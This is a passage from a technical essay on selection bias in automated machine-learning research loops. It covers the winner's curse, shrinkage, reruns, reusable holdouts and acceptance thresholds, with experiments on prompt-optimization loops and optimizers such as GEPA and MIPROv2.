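So far the developer has chosen which results the model sees, but a model that learns as it goes also influences this, because it collects more data on the ideas it favours. In the twenty-idea example, an idea truly worth half a point has a 31% chance of a negative score in its first run. If the model drops every idea with a negative first score, it will never collect the data that could correct its mistake about this one.

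A learner that repeats what succeeded will keep testing the ideas it overrates, and so discover its mistake, but it stops testing those it underrates. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which wouldn't sit even on a cold stove lid after sitting on a hot one. They showed that the effect makes learners avoid risky and novel options.

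The two families illustrate the bias against risk. Suppose the laboratory runs each idea once, drops those with negative scores and reruns the others until almost no noise remains. The rerun ideas end up with a recorded gain of about zero, which is the true gain of every idea in both families, but the dropped ones keep their unlucky first scores. The average recorded gain is then −0.2 points for the quiet family and −0.8 for the noisy one. A learner trained on these records comes to avoid the noisy family, even though a learner shown only the winners of single runs came to prefer it.

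The bias can arise even if the learner doesn't drop an idea completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, because the later payoffs dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average +1, the ten new ones bring the expected average down to 1/6. If they average −1, the single new one brings it up only to −2/3.

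Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this negative bias occurs with a wide class of methods, including several standard algorithms for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs. The main condition is that a better record never makes the method less likely to try an option again. In their smallest example, the method tries two options once each, then tries the one with the better record again. If both options succeed half the time, each will appear to succeed only about 44% of the time on average. In their simulations, the bias was smaller when the method deliberately went back to options it had tried only a few times.

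This bias is compatible with the winner's curse because the two affect different numbers. The winner's score is too high when it is selected. The average over everything the method has tried, including what it gave up on, is too low once the favourites have had extra runs. An archive of automated research can contain both errors, with inflated scores for recent winners that nobody has rerun and deflated scores for ideas abandoned after one attempt.

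Taking account of the number of runs reduces the bias. Denrell shows that a learner who does this correctly, and starts with a correct idea of how payoffs vary, has no bias on average. Most such learners still underestimate the option, but a few overestimate it by enough to balance the average. Denrell and March found that learners who adapt slowly or imprecisely are also less biased against risky and new options, but they stay longer with bad ones.

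Reinforcement learning can have this effect even when every update is right on average, because the updates use only results from ideas that the proposer currently suggests. If a few unlucky results make the proposer stop suggesting some kind of idea, no new results for that kind will come in to correct the error.

### When success spreads methods

A community that copies its successful members can learn from luck, just as a single model can. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) simulated scientists who gave up their own theories, wholly or partly, for ones that seemed to do better. The more strongly they followed success, the better their theories looked on average (a correlation of 0.17), but the theories' actual quality did not improve and, if anything, fell slightly (−0.05). The worst theories improved and the best got much worse (−0.57), so copying made the theories more alike.

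A method of testing ideas may also spread in this way. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) describes a simulation in which 100 laboratories tested hypotheses, only 10% of which were true. More effort gave a laboratory fewer false positives but also fewer experiments. Laboratories could publish any positive result on a new hypothesis but no negative results. From time to time an old laboratory closed, and a new one copied, with small random changes, the methods of the most successful of ten laboratories chosen at random. No laboratory cheated or even tried to publish more.

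Effort fell anyway, and the share of false results among the published ones rose. Under the model's formulas, a laboratory at the starting level of effort has a false-positive rate of 5% and publishes a new finding in about 8% of time steps. A laboratory that puts in a fifth of that effort has a false-positive rate of 20%, but it publishes in about 20% of time steps, so others copy it more often. About 69% of its findings are false, compared with 36% for the careful laboratory.

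Smaldino and McElreath then made replication common and penalized failures heavily. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its lowest level, though more slowly. A simpler version of the model explains why. With enough replication, careful laboratories did better on average, but some careless ones were never caught, and these had the highest total rewards. New laboratories copied the top performers, so careless methods spread.

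In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023), Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues rebuilt the simulation from its description and found a programming error. The original code ignored changes in how often each laboratory chose to replicate. Correcting this did not change the main conclusion, but nearly all the laboratories now took up replication for a while. They did so because journals accepted every replication, and they put less and less effort into it. Once effort was low enough, new findings became more rewarding again, and replication declined.

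A proposer that also designs its own experiments could drift in the same direction. If the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 1 point, a useless idea has a 16% chance of showing a gain above 1 point. Averaged over four seeds, the chance is 2.3%. A proposer that runs each idea once can test four times as many ideas with the same compute, so it will collect about 28 times as many false wins. If training rewards those wins, it will favour running fewer seeds, even if no one intended that.

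## What shrinkage, reruns and replication thresholds can correct in theory

A laboratory that knows how noisy its experiments are can correct a lucky score by shrinking it, without rerunning anything. It can also rerun the top-scoring experiment, or reject every idea whose results stay below a threshold. These remedies correct different errors, and one that suits a single decision may do harm when a developer applies it to a whole training dataset.

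### Pulling a score toward the average

The shrinkage formula, which came from regression earlier, also follows from weighing two pieces of evidence about an idea. One is its score m, whose noise has variance e². The other is the prior, meaning what the laboratory knows about comparable ideas, whose true gains average μ with variance s². When both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule weights each by the inverse of its variance, and the expected true gain is

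(m/e² + μ/s²) / (1/e² + 1/s²) = (s²m + e²μ) / (s² + e²) = μ + h²(m − μ)

Bayes' rule also gives the remaining uncertainty, a standard deviation of √(s²e² / (s² + e²)). In the twenty-idea example this is 0.45 points, so the winner, with its expected gain of 0.42, still has about an 18% chance of doing harm.

Whether shrinkage adds bias or removes it depends on what one holds fixed, as Van Zwet and Cator (2020) show in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*. If one idea with a true gain of 1 point is measured many times, the raw scores average 1 and the shrunken ones only 0.2, so shrinkage looks biased. This is the sense in which statisticians often describe it as accepting some bias in return for less noise. But among all the ideas that scored 1 point, the true gains average 0.2, so the raw scores are biased and the shrunken ones are right on average. The second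 case applies to a laboratory, which knows an idea's score but not its true gain. Van Zwet and Cator also prove that as selection gets stricter, raw scores overstate the size of the selected effects by more, while the average error of the shrunken scores disappears.

Shrinkage changes the ranking only when the noise or the priors differ between results. With μ = 0 and s = 0.5, a gain of 3.0 points measured with noise of 2 shrinks to 0.18, while a gain of 1.0 measured with noise of 0.5 shrinks to 0.50. Unequal priors can also reverse the order, even when s = 0.5 and the noise is 1 for both results. If one kind of idea loses 1 point on average and another averages zero, a measured gain of 2.0 from the worse kind shrinks to −0.4, while a gain of 1.5 from the better kind shrinks to 0.3.

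### Estimating how much ideas really differ

Laboratories rarely know μ and s in advance, but empirical Bayes methods can estimate them from the results. If a laboratory runs each idea with r seeds, the differences between runs of the same idea give an estimate of e². The averages over r seeds have variance s² + e²/r across ideas, so subtracting e²/r from the observed variance leaves an estimate of s². With two runs per idea, the correlation between first and second scores across ideas estimates h² directly, because the two runs share only the true gain.

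One run per idea isn't enough to separate merit from noise, because both contribute to the spread of the scores. Hu and Tang estimate the noise from the answers to individual test questions and subtract it from the spread of the candidates' scores. This accounts for luck in the choice of questions but not in the training seed.

Small batches give poor estimates of s². Suppose the laboratory in the twenty-idea example knows that its noise variance is exactly 1. The measured gains should have a variance of 1.25, but an estimate of that variance from twenty scores has a standard error of about 0.41. Subtracting the noise variance gives an s² of 0.25 with the same standard error. In roughly 29% of batches, the variance of the scores falls below the noise variance. The usual procedure then sets s² to zero and shrinks every score to the average, so all the ideas get the same estimate. With 500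 ideas, the standard error falls to 0.08. Berman and colleagues also list the noisy estimate of the spread as a main weakness of empirical Bayes when there are few options.

A laboratory with thousands of results can do without the assumption that true gains follow a bell curve. Tweedie's formula, which *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) extends to unequal noise, gives the expected true gain as

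m + e² × (slope of ln f at m)

where f is the density of measured gains, a smoothed histogram of the scores. The noise still has to follow a bell curve. Where high scores quickly become rarer, the slope is steeply negative and the formula pulls the score down a long way. If f is itself a bell curve, the slope is −(m − μ)/(s² + e²) and the ordinary shrinkage formula comes out. The weak point is the far right of the histogram, where there are few results and the slope is hard to estimate, because that is where the winners are.

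### When shrinkage gives the wrong answer

A wrong prior can make a harmful idea look useful even after shrinkage. If the twenty ideas really average a loss of 1 point but the laboratory assumes an average of zero, it shrinks the winner's measured gain of 1.09 points to 0.22, when the true effect is a loss of 0.58. Overestimating the spread of true gains leads to too little shrinkage. If the laboratory assumes s = 1 when it is really 0.5, it shrinks a winner's measured gain of 2.09 points to 1.04 instead of 0.42. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to the prior after selection. They give each experiment its own shrinkage factor so that a mistaken prior distorts the estimates less.

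Ordinary shrinkage pulls each score toward the batch average, so it cannot remove an error that all candidates share, such as an unlucky baseline run. Hu and Tang's version of the formula therefore separately shrinks the batch average toward the long-run average μ. With twenty ideas and half of the noise variance shared, if a batch averages 1 point above μ, the laboratory should raise its expectation for that batch by only 0.02 points. This works if μ comes from many earlier batches with their own baselines and questions. If μ comes from the same batch, or if some batches really are better than others, the laboratory can tell whether the batch is good or the baseline was unlucky only by rerunning the baseline.

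Shrinkage can also hide a breakthrough. Suppose that 99 ideas in 100 have true gains with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and that the hundredth comes from a rare kind with a standard deviation of 4. The overall standard deviation is still 0.5, so with noise of 1 point the normal formula shrinks every score to a fifth. The correct calculation first asks how likely each kind of idea was to produce the score:

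| Measured gain | Normal formula | Allowing for rare large gains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 5.6 |

A score of 2 almost certainly comes from an ordinary idea with some luck, so it should be shrunk more than the normal formula shrinks it. A score of 6 is next to impossible for an ordinary idea, so it should hardly be shrunk at all. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) sets out this kind of mixture for online experiments and gives the estimate as a simple weighted sum. But the mixture helps only if the noise has no long tail of its own. If faulty scoring code sometimes adds 6 points, the same calculation will treat nearly all of those points as real.

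### What a fresh rerun settles

A rerun can correct the winner's curse without a prior. New seeds and new test questions bring new noise that didn't affect which idea was chosen, so the rerun's result is right on average. In the twenty-idea example, it averages 0.42 points.

The laboratory benefits from this only if it keeps the two scores separate. If it averages the winning score with the rerun, half of the overstatement remains, about 0.84 points. A single rerun also has a standard error of 1 point, more than twice the gain it measures, and reducing that to a quarter of a point takes sixteen runs. In Hu and Tang's search loops, scoring the starting and current versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gains, using a tenth of the nominal evaluation budget. The typical error of a single estimate, however, fell only from 15.5 to 5.7 percentage points.

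A rerun also does not make the chosen idea any better. If the laboratory keeps the winner whatever the rerun shows, it only gets a better estimate of the same 0.42 points. The rerun improves the outcome only when it can change the decision, for instance if the laboratory would return to the baseline or switch to the runner-up after a poor result.

When reruns are used to choose between ideas, the winner's rerun score is also biased upward. Suppose the laboratory reruns its top five ideas once each and keeps the one with the highest rerun score. That idea's true gain averages about 0.5 points, a little more than before, but its rerun score averages about 1.55. The overstatement falls from 1.67 points to 1.06, and an unbiased estimate would need a third run.

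Setting aside part of the original data for estimation works like a rerun, but it leaves fewer runs for choosing the winner. If the laboratory has four seeds per idea and uses two to choose and two to estimate, the winner's true gain averages 0.54 points, compared with 0.66 when all four seeds are used to choose. Cross-fitting recovers some precision by swapping the two halves and averaging the two estimates, though these may belong to different winners. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that cross-fitting was among the best methods for removing bias when the options were similar, while raw scores did best when the differences were large. Shrinkage uses every run for both choosing and estimating, but its accuracy depends on the prior.

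### Why a reused held-out set wears out

A held-out set gives an unbiased estimate of a program's performance as long as nothing about the program depends on that set. Once a developer uses the held-out score to decide what to try next, later programs depend on chance features of those particular questions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) argues that this dependence invalidates the usual margins of error in machine-learning benchmarks.

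In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a label decided by a coin toss. No rule can predict such labels more than half the time. Their simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard error in each, and let up to 500 of them vote on the label. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both the training and held-out sets.

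The normal model explains the figure. About 500 of the 10,000 variables pass this check by chance. Because the check removed the weaker ones, those that remain lean the right way on the held-out examples by an average of 1.53 standard errors, or 0.0153. That is too little to notice in one variable, but across 500 variables it adds up to 7.6, while the random part of the vote has a standard deviation of about 22. This shift of a third of a standard deviation is enough to make the vote right 63% of the time. The analyst tested only one final classifier, but built it using thousands of earlier looks at the held-out set.

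The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues limits how much a developer learns about the held-out data from each query. The developer can use the training set freely but can reach the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares each program's scores on the two sets. If the scores differ by less than a slightly randomized tolerance, Thresholdout returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

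The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one record. If the answers reveal little about any single held-out example, the developer can't fit programs to those examples, even by accident. On the random data, Thresholdout reported accuracies close to the true 50%. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

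In a search loop, the selection set would take the place of the training set. In theory, the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the training score misleads only occasionally. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of misleading scores it can handle grows only with the square of that size. A search loop selects programs for high scores on its selection set, so its winners are the programs whose scores are likely to mislead and use up that limit.

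The tolerance is a more practical obstacle, because in the experiment it was 4 percentage points, far more than the half-point gains in the twenty-idea example. Guaranteeing answers accurate to within half a point for 1,000 programs, with 95% confidence, would take on the order of 400,000 held-out questions, before allowing for the budget and some large constant factors. Thresholdout also deals only with luck in the choice of examples, so the laboratory still has to average results over seeds.

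*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies a similar idea to competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so teams can't build on small lucky gains. This again reduces precision. Halving the guaranteed error takes eight times as many questions with the Ladder, compared with four times as many with fresh questions and between five and six times as many with a randomized variant in *Climbing a shaky ladder*.

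### How high to set the bar

An acceptance bar follows directly from shrinkage. If adopting an idea costs nothing, a laboratory should accept it when its expected true gain is above zero. Solving μ + h²(m − μ) > 0 for the measured gain gives

m > −μe²/s²

*A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (Goldberg and Johndrow, 2017) derives the same bar by minimizing the expected loss from wrong decisions. If ideas make results worse by half a point on average, with s = 0.5 and noise of 1 point, the bar is 2 points. Running four seeds per idea reduces e² to 0.25 and the bar to half a point. If the average effect is zero, the bar is also zero, and greedy acceptance is the best rule for a single decision on fresh data.

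Adopting an idea often has a drawback, such as slower code. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) recommend implementing an idea when its expected gain outweighs its drawbacks. If the laboratory in the twenty-idea example wants an expected true gain of at least 1 point, it needs a measured gain of at least 5 points, because the expected true gain is a fifth of the measured gain.

Most researchers set the threshold with a p-value, the chance that a worthless idea would score at least as high. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) proves that a p-value threshold can reproduce the best decisions exactly, but only if it changes with the prior and the amount of data. When ideas average −0.5, the right one-sided p-value is 0.023 for a single run and 0.16 for four seeds. The usual 0.05 is too lenient for a single run, where an idea that just passes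 has an expected loss of 0.07 points, and too strict for four seeds. When ideas average zero, the right p-value is 0.5.

A bar that falls as the evidence improves also reduces what a proposer gains by running few seeds. With μ = −0.5, about 1.3% of ideas pass after one run and 7.9% after four. Four seeds therefore produce about one and a half times as many accepted ideas per run as one seed, whereas a fixed bar would have favoured single runs. Sudijono and colleagues warn that each experimenter will instead want more than a fair share of the data, to face a lower bar.

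These thresholds assume that the laboratory knows the prior and that accepting an idea doesn't affect later decisions. Both assumptions are probably false in a loop that reuses its test questions, and Hu and Tang found no overall benefit from the calibrated thresholds they tried in such a loop.

### Many tests and inflated passes

A p-value threshold must account for how many ideas the laboratory tried. If twenty worthless ideas each have a 5% chance of passing, at least one passes in 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of batches. Requiring a second, independent pass reduces the chance to 0.25% for each idea and about 5% for the batch. This adds few runs, because only the ideas that pass the first time are rerun, on average one in twenty.

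The second run must be independent of the first. Reusing the baseline run or the test questions carries over part of the first run's luck. If all the noise comes from the choice of questions and both runs use the same ones, every idea that passes once will pass again, and the figure stays at 64%.

Stricter rules also reject more good ideas. An idea worth 1 point, measured with 1 point of noise, passes a single test 26% of the time and two in a row only 7% of the time. Averaging two runs and requiring a p-value below 0.0025 for the average rejects worthless ideas just as often and passes 8% of the good ones, but the laboratory then has to run every idea twice.

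A bar derived from a correct prior doesn't need to rise with the number of ideas. If the true effects of twenty ideas average −0.5 points, the highest measured effect will average 1.59. That is below the bar of 2, and an idea with that measurement is expected to cause a small loss. Goldberg and Johndrow suggest that the common p-value cutoff of 0.05, which is much stricter than their eBay data justified, may remain in use as a makeshift guard against teams that keep testing variants until one passes.

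Results that pass a significance threshold are still inflated, however strict the threshold. An idea with a true gain of half a point and noise of 1 point needs luck to pass at 0.05, and its measured gain averages 2.14 points when it does. At 0.0025, the standard Bonferroni threshold for twenty tests, the average rises to 3.15 points. The stricter threshold admits fewer worthless ideas but inflates the measured gains of those it admits by more. Van Zwet and Cator prove that this holds in general, and that the inflation is worst when an experiment has little chance of detecting the effect. More data per idea reduces the inflation. With four seeds, the same idea's measured gain averages 1.12 points when it passes at 0.05.

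A confirming run also overstates the gain if the laboratory counts it only when it passes. The half-point idea that passes two tests in a row measures 2.14 points on average in both, so the second run seems to confirm a gain that is more than four times the true one. To correct this, the laboratory needs either shrinkage or a further run that it will report whatever the result. The usual margins of error don't reveal the problem. Van Zwet and Cator also show that a 95% interval contains the true effect less than 95% of the time when the experiment had a 50% chance of passing or less.

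### How to spend eighty runs

More seeds per idea leave fewer ideas to choose from. With s = 0.5 and noise of 1 point per run, a budget of eighty runs gives these averages:

| Ideas | Runs per idea | Winner's true gain | Winner's measured gain | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 0.54 | 2.71 | 2.17 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.62 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.66 | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
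| 5 | 16 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.13 |

Testing twenty ideas with four seeds each gives the best outcome, but anything from ten to forty ideas comes within 0.04 points of it. The overstatement changes much more, falling by three quarters from forty ideas to ten. A laboratory that also wants a reliable estimate can therefore test fewer ideas with more seeds each and get nearly the same outcome.

Splitting the runs into two stages does better than any of these plans. Suppose the laboratory runs forty ideas once, runs the best ten four more times each, and picks the one with the highest five-run average. The winner's true gain is then about 0.77 points, but its five-run average is about 1.39, so the average still needs shrinking. The ordinary formula, with the reliability of five runs (0.56), shrinks it correctly without any adjustment for how the idea was selected.

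The problem is different when a laboratory can adopt every promising idea instead of just one. Sudijono and colleagues study this problem for Netflix, where many tests share a fixed pool of users. If the gains in the table's setting add up, running eighty ideas once and keeping every idea with a positive score yields about 7.1 points in total, against 2.8 for twenty ideas with four seeds each. This advantage disappears when most ideas do harm. With an average effect of −0.5 points and the correct threshold for keeping ideas, eighty single runs yield a total of 0.08 points, and twenty ideas with four seeds each yield 0.25.

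The best plan also depends on how rare big successes are. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) showed in *A/B Testing* that a small test is enough to detect a very large effect, so when most of the value lies in rare breakthroughs, it is better to test many ideas briefly. In the mixture described earlier, one idea in a hundred has unusually large effects, good or bad. A set of eighty ideas has a 55% chance of containing at least one of these, compared with 18% for a set of twenty.

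### What the corrections do to training data

A decision about one idea depends on that idea's estimate, but a judge learns from averages over many ideas, which already reduce the noise. Shrinking its training targets can therefore correct for the same noise twice. For example, a judge trained on raw scores can learn that ideas about training data are 0.2 points better on average than ideas about network design. If the developer first shrinks every score to a fifth of its distance from the overall average, the judge learns a difference of only 0.04 points. When all scores are equally noisy, this doesn't change how the judge ranks ideas, but its forecasts are too close to the overall average. The developer can avoid this by shrinking each score toward the average for its kind of idea, or by keeping the raw scores and giving noisier ones less weight in training, because these weights depend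 on how the laboratory ran the experiment and not on the result.

Shrinkage is more useful for deciding which ideas a proposer should imitate. In the earlier example, the quiet family has noise of 0.5 points and the noisy family has noise of 2. If true gains in both average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the developer keeps ideas whose shrunken gain is above half a point, a quiet idea has to measure above 1 point and a noisy one above 8.5. Out of a thousand ideas in each family, about 79 quiet ones pass and practically no noisy ones. This keeps lucky noisy ideas out of the training set, but the proposer learns to suggest only ideas that are easy to measure, although the noisy family contains just as many good ones. Shrunken rewards in reinforcement learning have a similar effect. A true gain of 1 point would earn an average reward of 0.5 in the quiet family and 0.06 in the noisy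 one, whereas the raw measured gain would average 1 point in both.

Rerunning only the winners can distort an archive, much as dropping ideas after one bad run does. If no idea in either family improves anything and the developer replaces every score above 1 point with a rerun, the average recorded gain falls to −0.03 points in the quiet family and −0.70 in the noisy one. Entering every run as a separate example keeps both averages at zero. Rerunning a random sample of ideas would also avoid the problem.

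For pairs of ideas, the developer can replace the winner label with the probability that the winner is truly better. In the twenty-idea example, a measured difference of 1 point gives a probability of 62%. When two ideas are nearly equal, a winner label carries only 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the measured difference, so 100 pairs with their differences provide about as much information as 157 with winner labels alone. Probability labels recover most of the lost information. They also account for unequal noise, since a 3-point gap gives a 60% chance that the higher-scoring idea is better when both measurements are noisy and a 99.9% chance when both have little noise. A judge trained on these labels will be somewhat underconfident, because the labels are calculated without the information in the ideas' descriptions.

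Replication thresholds produce fewer positive labels, but a larger share of them are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ideas are worth 1 point, the rest are worth nothing, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. About 60 ideas pass one test at 0.05, and only 21% of those are good. About 6 pass two tests, and 59% of those are good. A proposer trained to imitate these 6 would copy fewer lucky results but have far fewer examples to learn from. The rejected ideas make poor negative examples because they include 93% of the good ones.

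Because a p-value accounts for each experiment's noise, worthless ideas from the noisy family no longer pass more often than those from the quiet family. But equally good ideas still have unequal chances of passing. An idea worth a full point passes a single test 64% of the time in the quiet family and 13% of the time in the noisy one, so a judge trained to predict which ideas pass will rate the idea from the quiet family higher.

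## Controlled experiments on loops that keep whatever scores better

Researchers can estimate how much of a loop's progress is luck by also scoring its programs on held-out questions that don't affect what it keeps. The loop's own scores give the measured gain, and the held-out scores estimate the true gain.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) works out a useful baseline, a greedy loop in which every proposal is exactly as good as the starting version and each version's score has independent noise. The second version tried has a one-in-two chance of scoring highest so far, the third one in three, and so on. These chances add up to an expected 2.9 accepted changes in 25 proposals and 4.2 in 99. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the final score after 99 proposals will be about 5 points above the first on average, while the average gain on a held-out test will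 be zero. A rising score and a list of accepted changes should therefore be expected even when nothing has improved.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang ran the most detailed experiments of this kind. In most of them, a small model from the open-weight Qwen family does a task by following a written instruction, and the same model rewrites that instruction. The three tasks are sorting questions by which of 50 types of answer they require (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Each run starts from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question."

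In each of 20 rounds, the model receives the current instruction with four examples of its mistakes and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions. Under greedy acceptance, it keeps the best version if it beats the current one. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 held-out questions.

Hu and Tang began with exploratory runs, and in some of them scored every rewrite on the held-out questions. On TREC, 75 to 100 percent of the first round's rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting version. In later rounds, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite made it worse in every setting. Larger models' rewrites were hardly better. When Hu and Tang picked each round's best rewrite using 16 questions, its lead over the round's average on other questions was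 only 1 to 51 percent of its lead on those 16. The selection model predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.06.

The exploratory runs had only three seeds per configuration. They also took the examples of mistakes from the selection set, so a larger set gave the model more to learn from as well as a more accurate score. Hu and Tang therefore pre-registered a second study, fixing its design and hypotheses in writing before the first run. It used new held-out questions, a separate pool of mistakes and eight seeds for each arm, meaning each combination of acceptance rule and selection-set size. With greedy acceptance, the results in percentage points were as follows (1.5B and 7B stand for the billions of parameters in the model):

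| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 questions | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final selection scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This difference was statistically significant in three of the four settings and just missed significance on Banking77. On that task, loops with 16 questions recorded a 12.5-point improvement while the instruction got slightly worse.

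A larger selection set led to better instructions on TREC, by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K the advantage was 1.6 points with a standard error of 2.2, so there may have been no advantage. No acceptance rule or set size gained more than 3.1 points on that task, and a more accurate score can't help much if little improvement is possible. GSM8K results were also noisier than the others. A model's answers can change slightly depending on what other requests the server is handling, and with the same instruction, up to 9.8 percent of the held-out questions were marked differently from one run to another.

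Starting from a single sentence makes these loops look more useful than they would be in most research, where somebody has already tuned the baseline. Hu and Tang also started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction that it had written in an earlier run. With 16 questions, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the held-out changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. These averages are exploratory, because Hu and Tang added four of the eight seeds after seeing the results of the first four.

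### Prompt optimizers and shortlists

Hu and Tang found the same optimism in two widely used prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA has a language model study a program's failures and rewrite its instruction, builds up a pool of the revised programs, and returns the one with the highest score on a validation set. MIPROv2 first writes a set of instructions, then searches among them. GEPA's developers report their results on separate test sets, so Hu and Tang's findings concern only the validation scores that guide the search.

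With 16 validation questions and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, GEPA's validation score on TREC rose by 38.8 points, but the program's real gain was 19.2 points. On Banking77, the validation gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, the validation score rose by 6.2 points although the program had become 0.9 points worse. With 256 questions, the validation and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

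However, the larger set didn't make GEPA's programs better, because scoring each program on more questions left fewer evaluations for trying new ones. After 2,250 evaluations on TREC, GEPA had collected 91 programs with 16 questions, for a real gain of 18.5 points, and 9 programs with 256 questions, for a real gain of 19.0. As in the calculation with eighty runs, very different ways of dividing the budget led to nearly the same true gain. Scores on the 16 questions overstated the gain by 26.5 points, while scores on the 256 understated it by about 2, so the small set was adequate for finding a good program but not for measuring how good it was.

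MIPROv2 gives a contrasting result, because its pool of instructions doesn't depend on the size of the validation set. On TREC, its real gain was 11.4 points with 256 validation questions and 5.8 with 16. On Banking77, the runs with 16 questions returned programs that were 1.6 points worse than the original, although their validation scores suggested a 5-point improvement.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the final step of such a search, when a developer chooses from a finished shortlist. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, using two search methods and four budgets. They then tested each shortlist on new questions and compared several ways of reporting the result. Their own method, SIREN, repeatedly splits these questions in half, weights each candidate by its score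 on one half, and uses those weights to average the candidates' scores on the other half.

Reporting the top score gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value. For random search on the law questions, it gave the wrong answer on whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 29 of 44 comparisons, while SIREN was wrong in 2 of them.

Only part of that excess is luck. The reference value uses SIREN's own weights, which give a candidate scoring 5 points higher than another only about 5 percent more weight. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and the top candidate exceeds it partly because it really is better. Another method in the comparison picks the top scorer on one half of the questions and reports its score on the other half. The plain top score exceeded that method's result by 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations of subject and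 search method. This gap is a fairer estimate of the winner's curse, and it is far smaller than the overstatement in Hu and Tang's 16-question loops. The verdicts against the default prompt also depend on the reference, so many of the 29 "wrong" ones may reflect a disagreement about what to report. SIREN's margins of error treat the shortlist as fixed, so they don't cover how the result might change if the search were repeated.

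### How a lucky version can block better ones

The possible lock-in mentioned earlier, in which a lucky score for the current version counts against later candidates, could be large when a loop reuses a small selection set. Suppose the current instruction would answer 60 percent of all questions correctly, but happened to get 12 of the 16 in the selection set, or 75 percent. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65 percent that doesn't share this luck will score 65 percent on average. The loop will usually reject it, because on average it will seem 10 points worse when it is really 5 points better.

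Some of Hu and Tang's results fit this pattern. In the pre-registered loops with 16 questions, the current version's undeserved advantage grew from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 points in the second half of the run. Changes accepted in the first round, before there was any lucky winner to beat, overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly the 9.0 the selection model predicts for fresh questions. Changes that had to beat an earlier winner overstated their gains by only 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 9.7. This smaller overstatement would be expected if candidates first had to make up for the earlier winner's luck.

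The exploratory runs also became stricter over time. The share of rewrites that scored higher than the current version on the selection set fell from 61 percent in the first round to 1.7 percent in the second half, while the share with a higher held-out score fell only from 50 to 16 percent. But most of those late held-out gains were small enough that they could have been noise, so the loops may not have rejected any real improvements.

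Hu and Tang did not isolate the mechanism. They ran a direct test in one exploratory setting with three seeds, comparing loops that reused their selection questions with otherwise identical loops that drew new ones every round, which removes the current version's advantage. The loops with new questions accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 for the others, but their final gain was smaller, at 14.4 points against 21.3. If lock-in had mainly blocked good rewrites, new questions should have helped. Since most rewrites do harm, the higher bar set by reused questions may instead have protected the program. The loops with new questions also produced fewer valid rewrites per round, which may explain part of the difference.

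### Can a stricter acceptance rule help?

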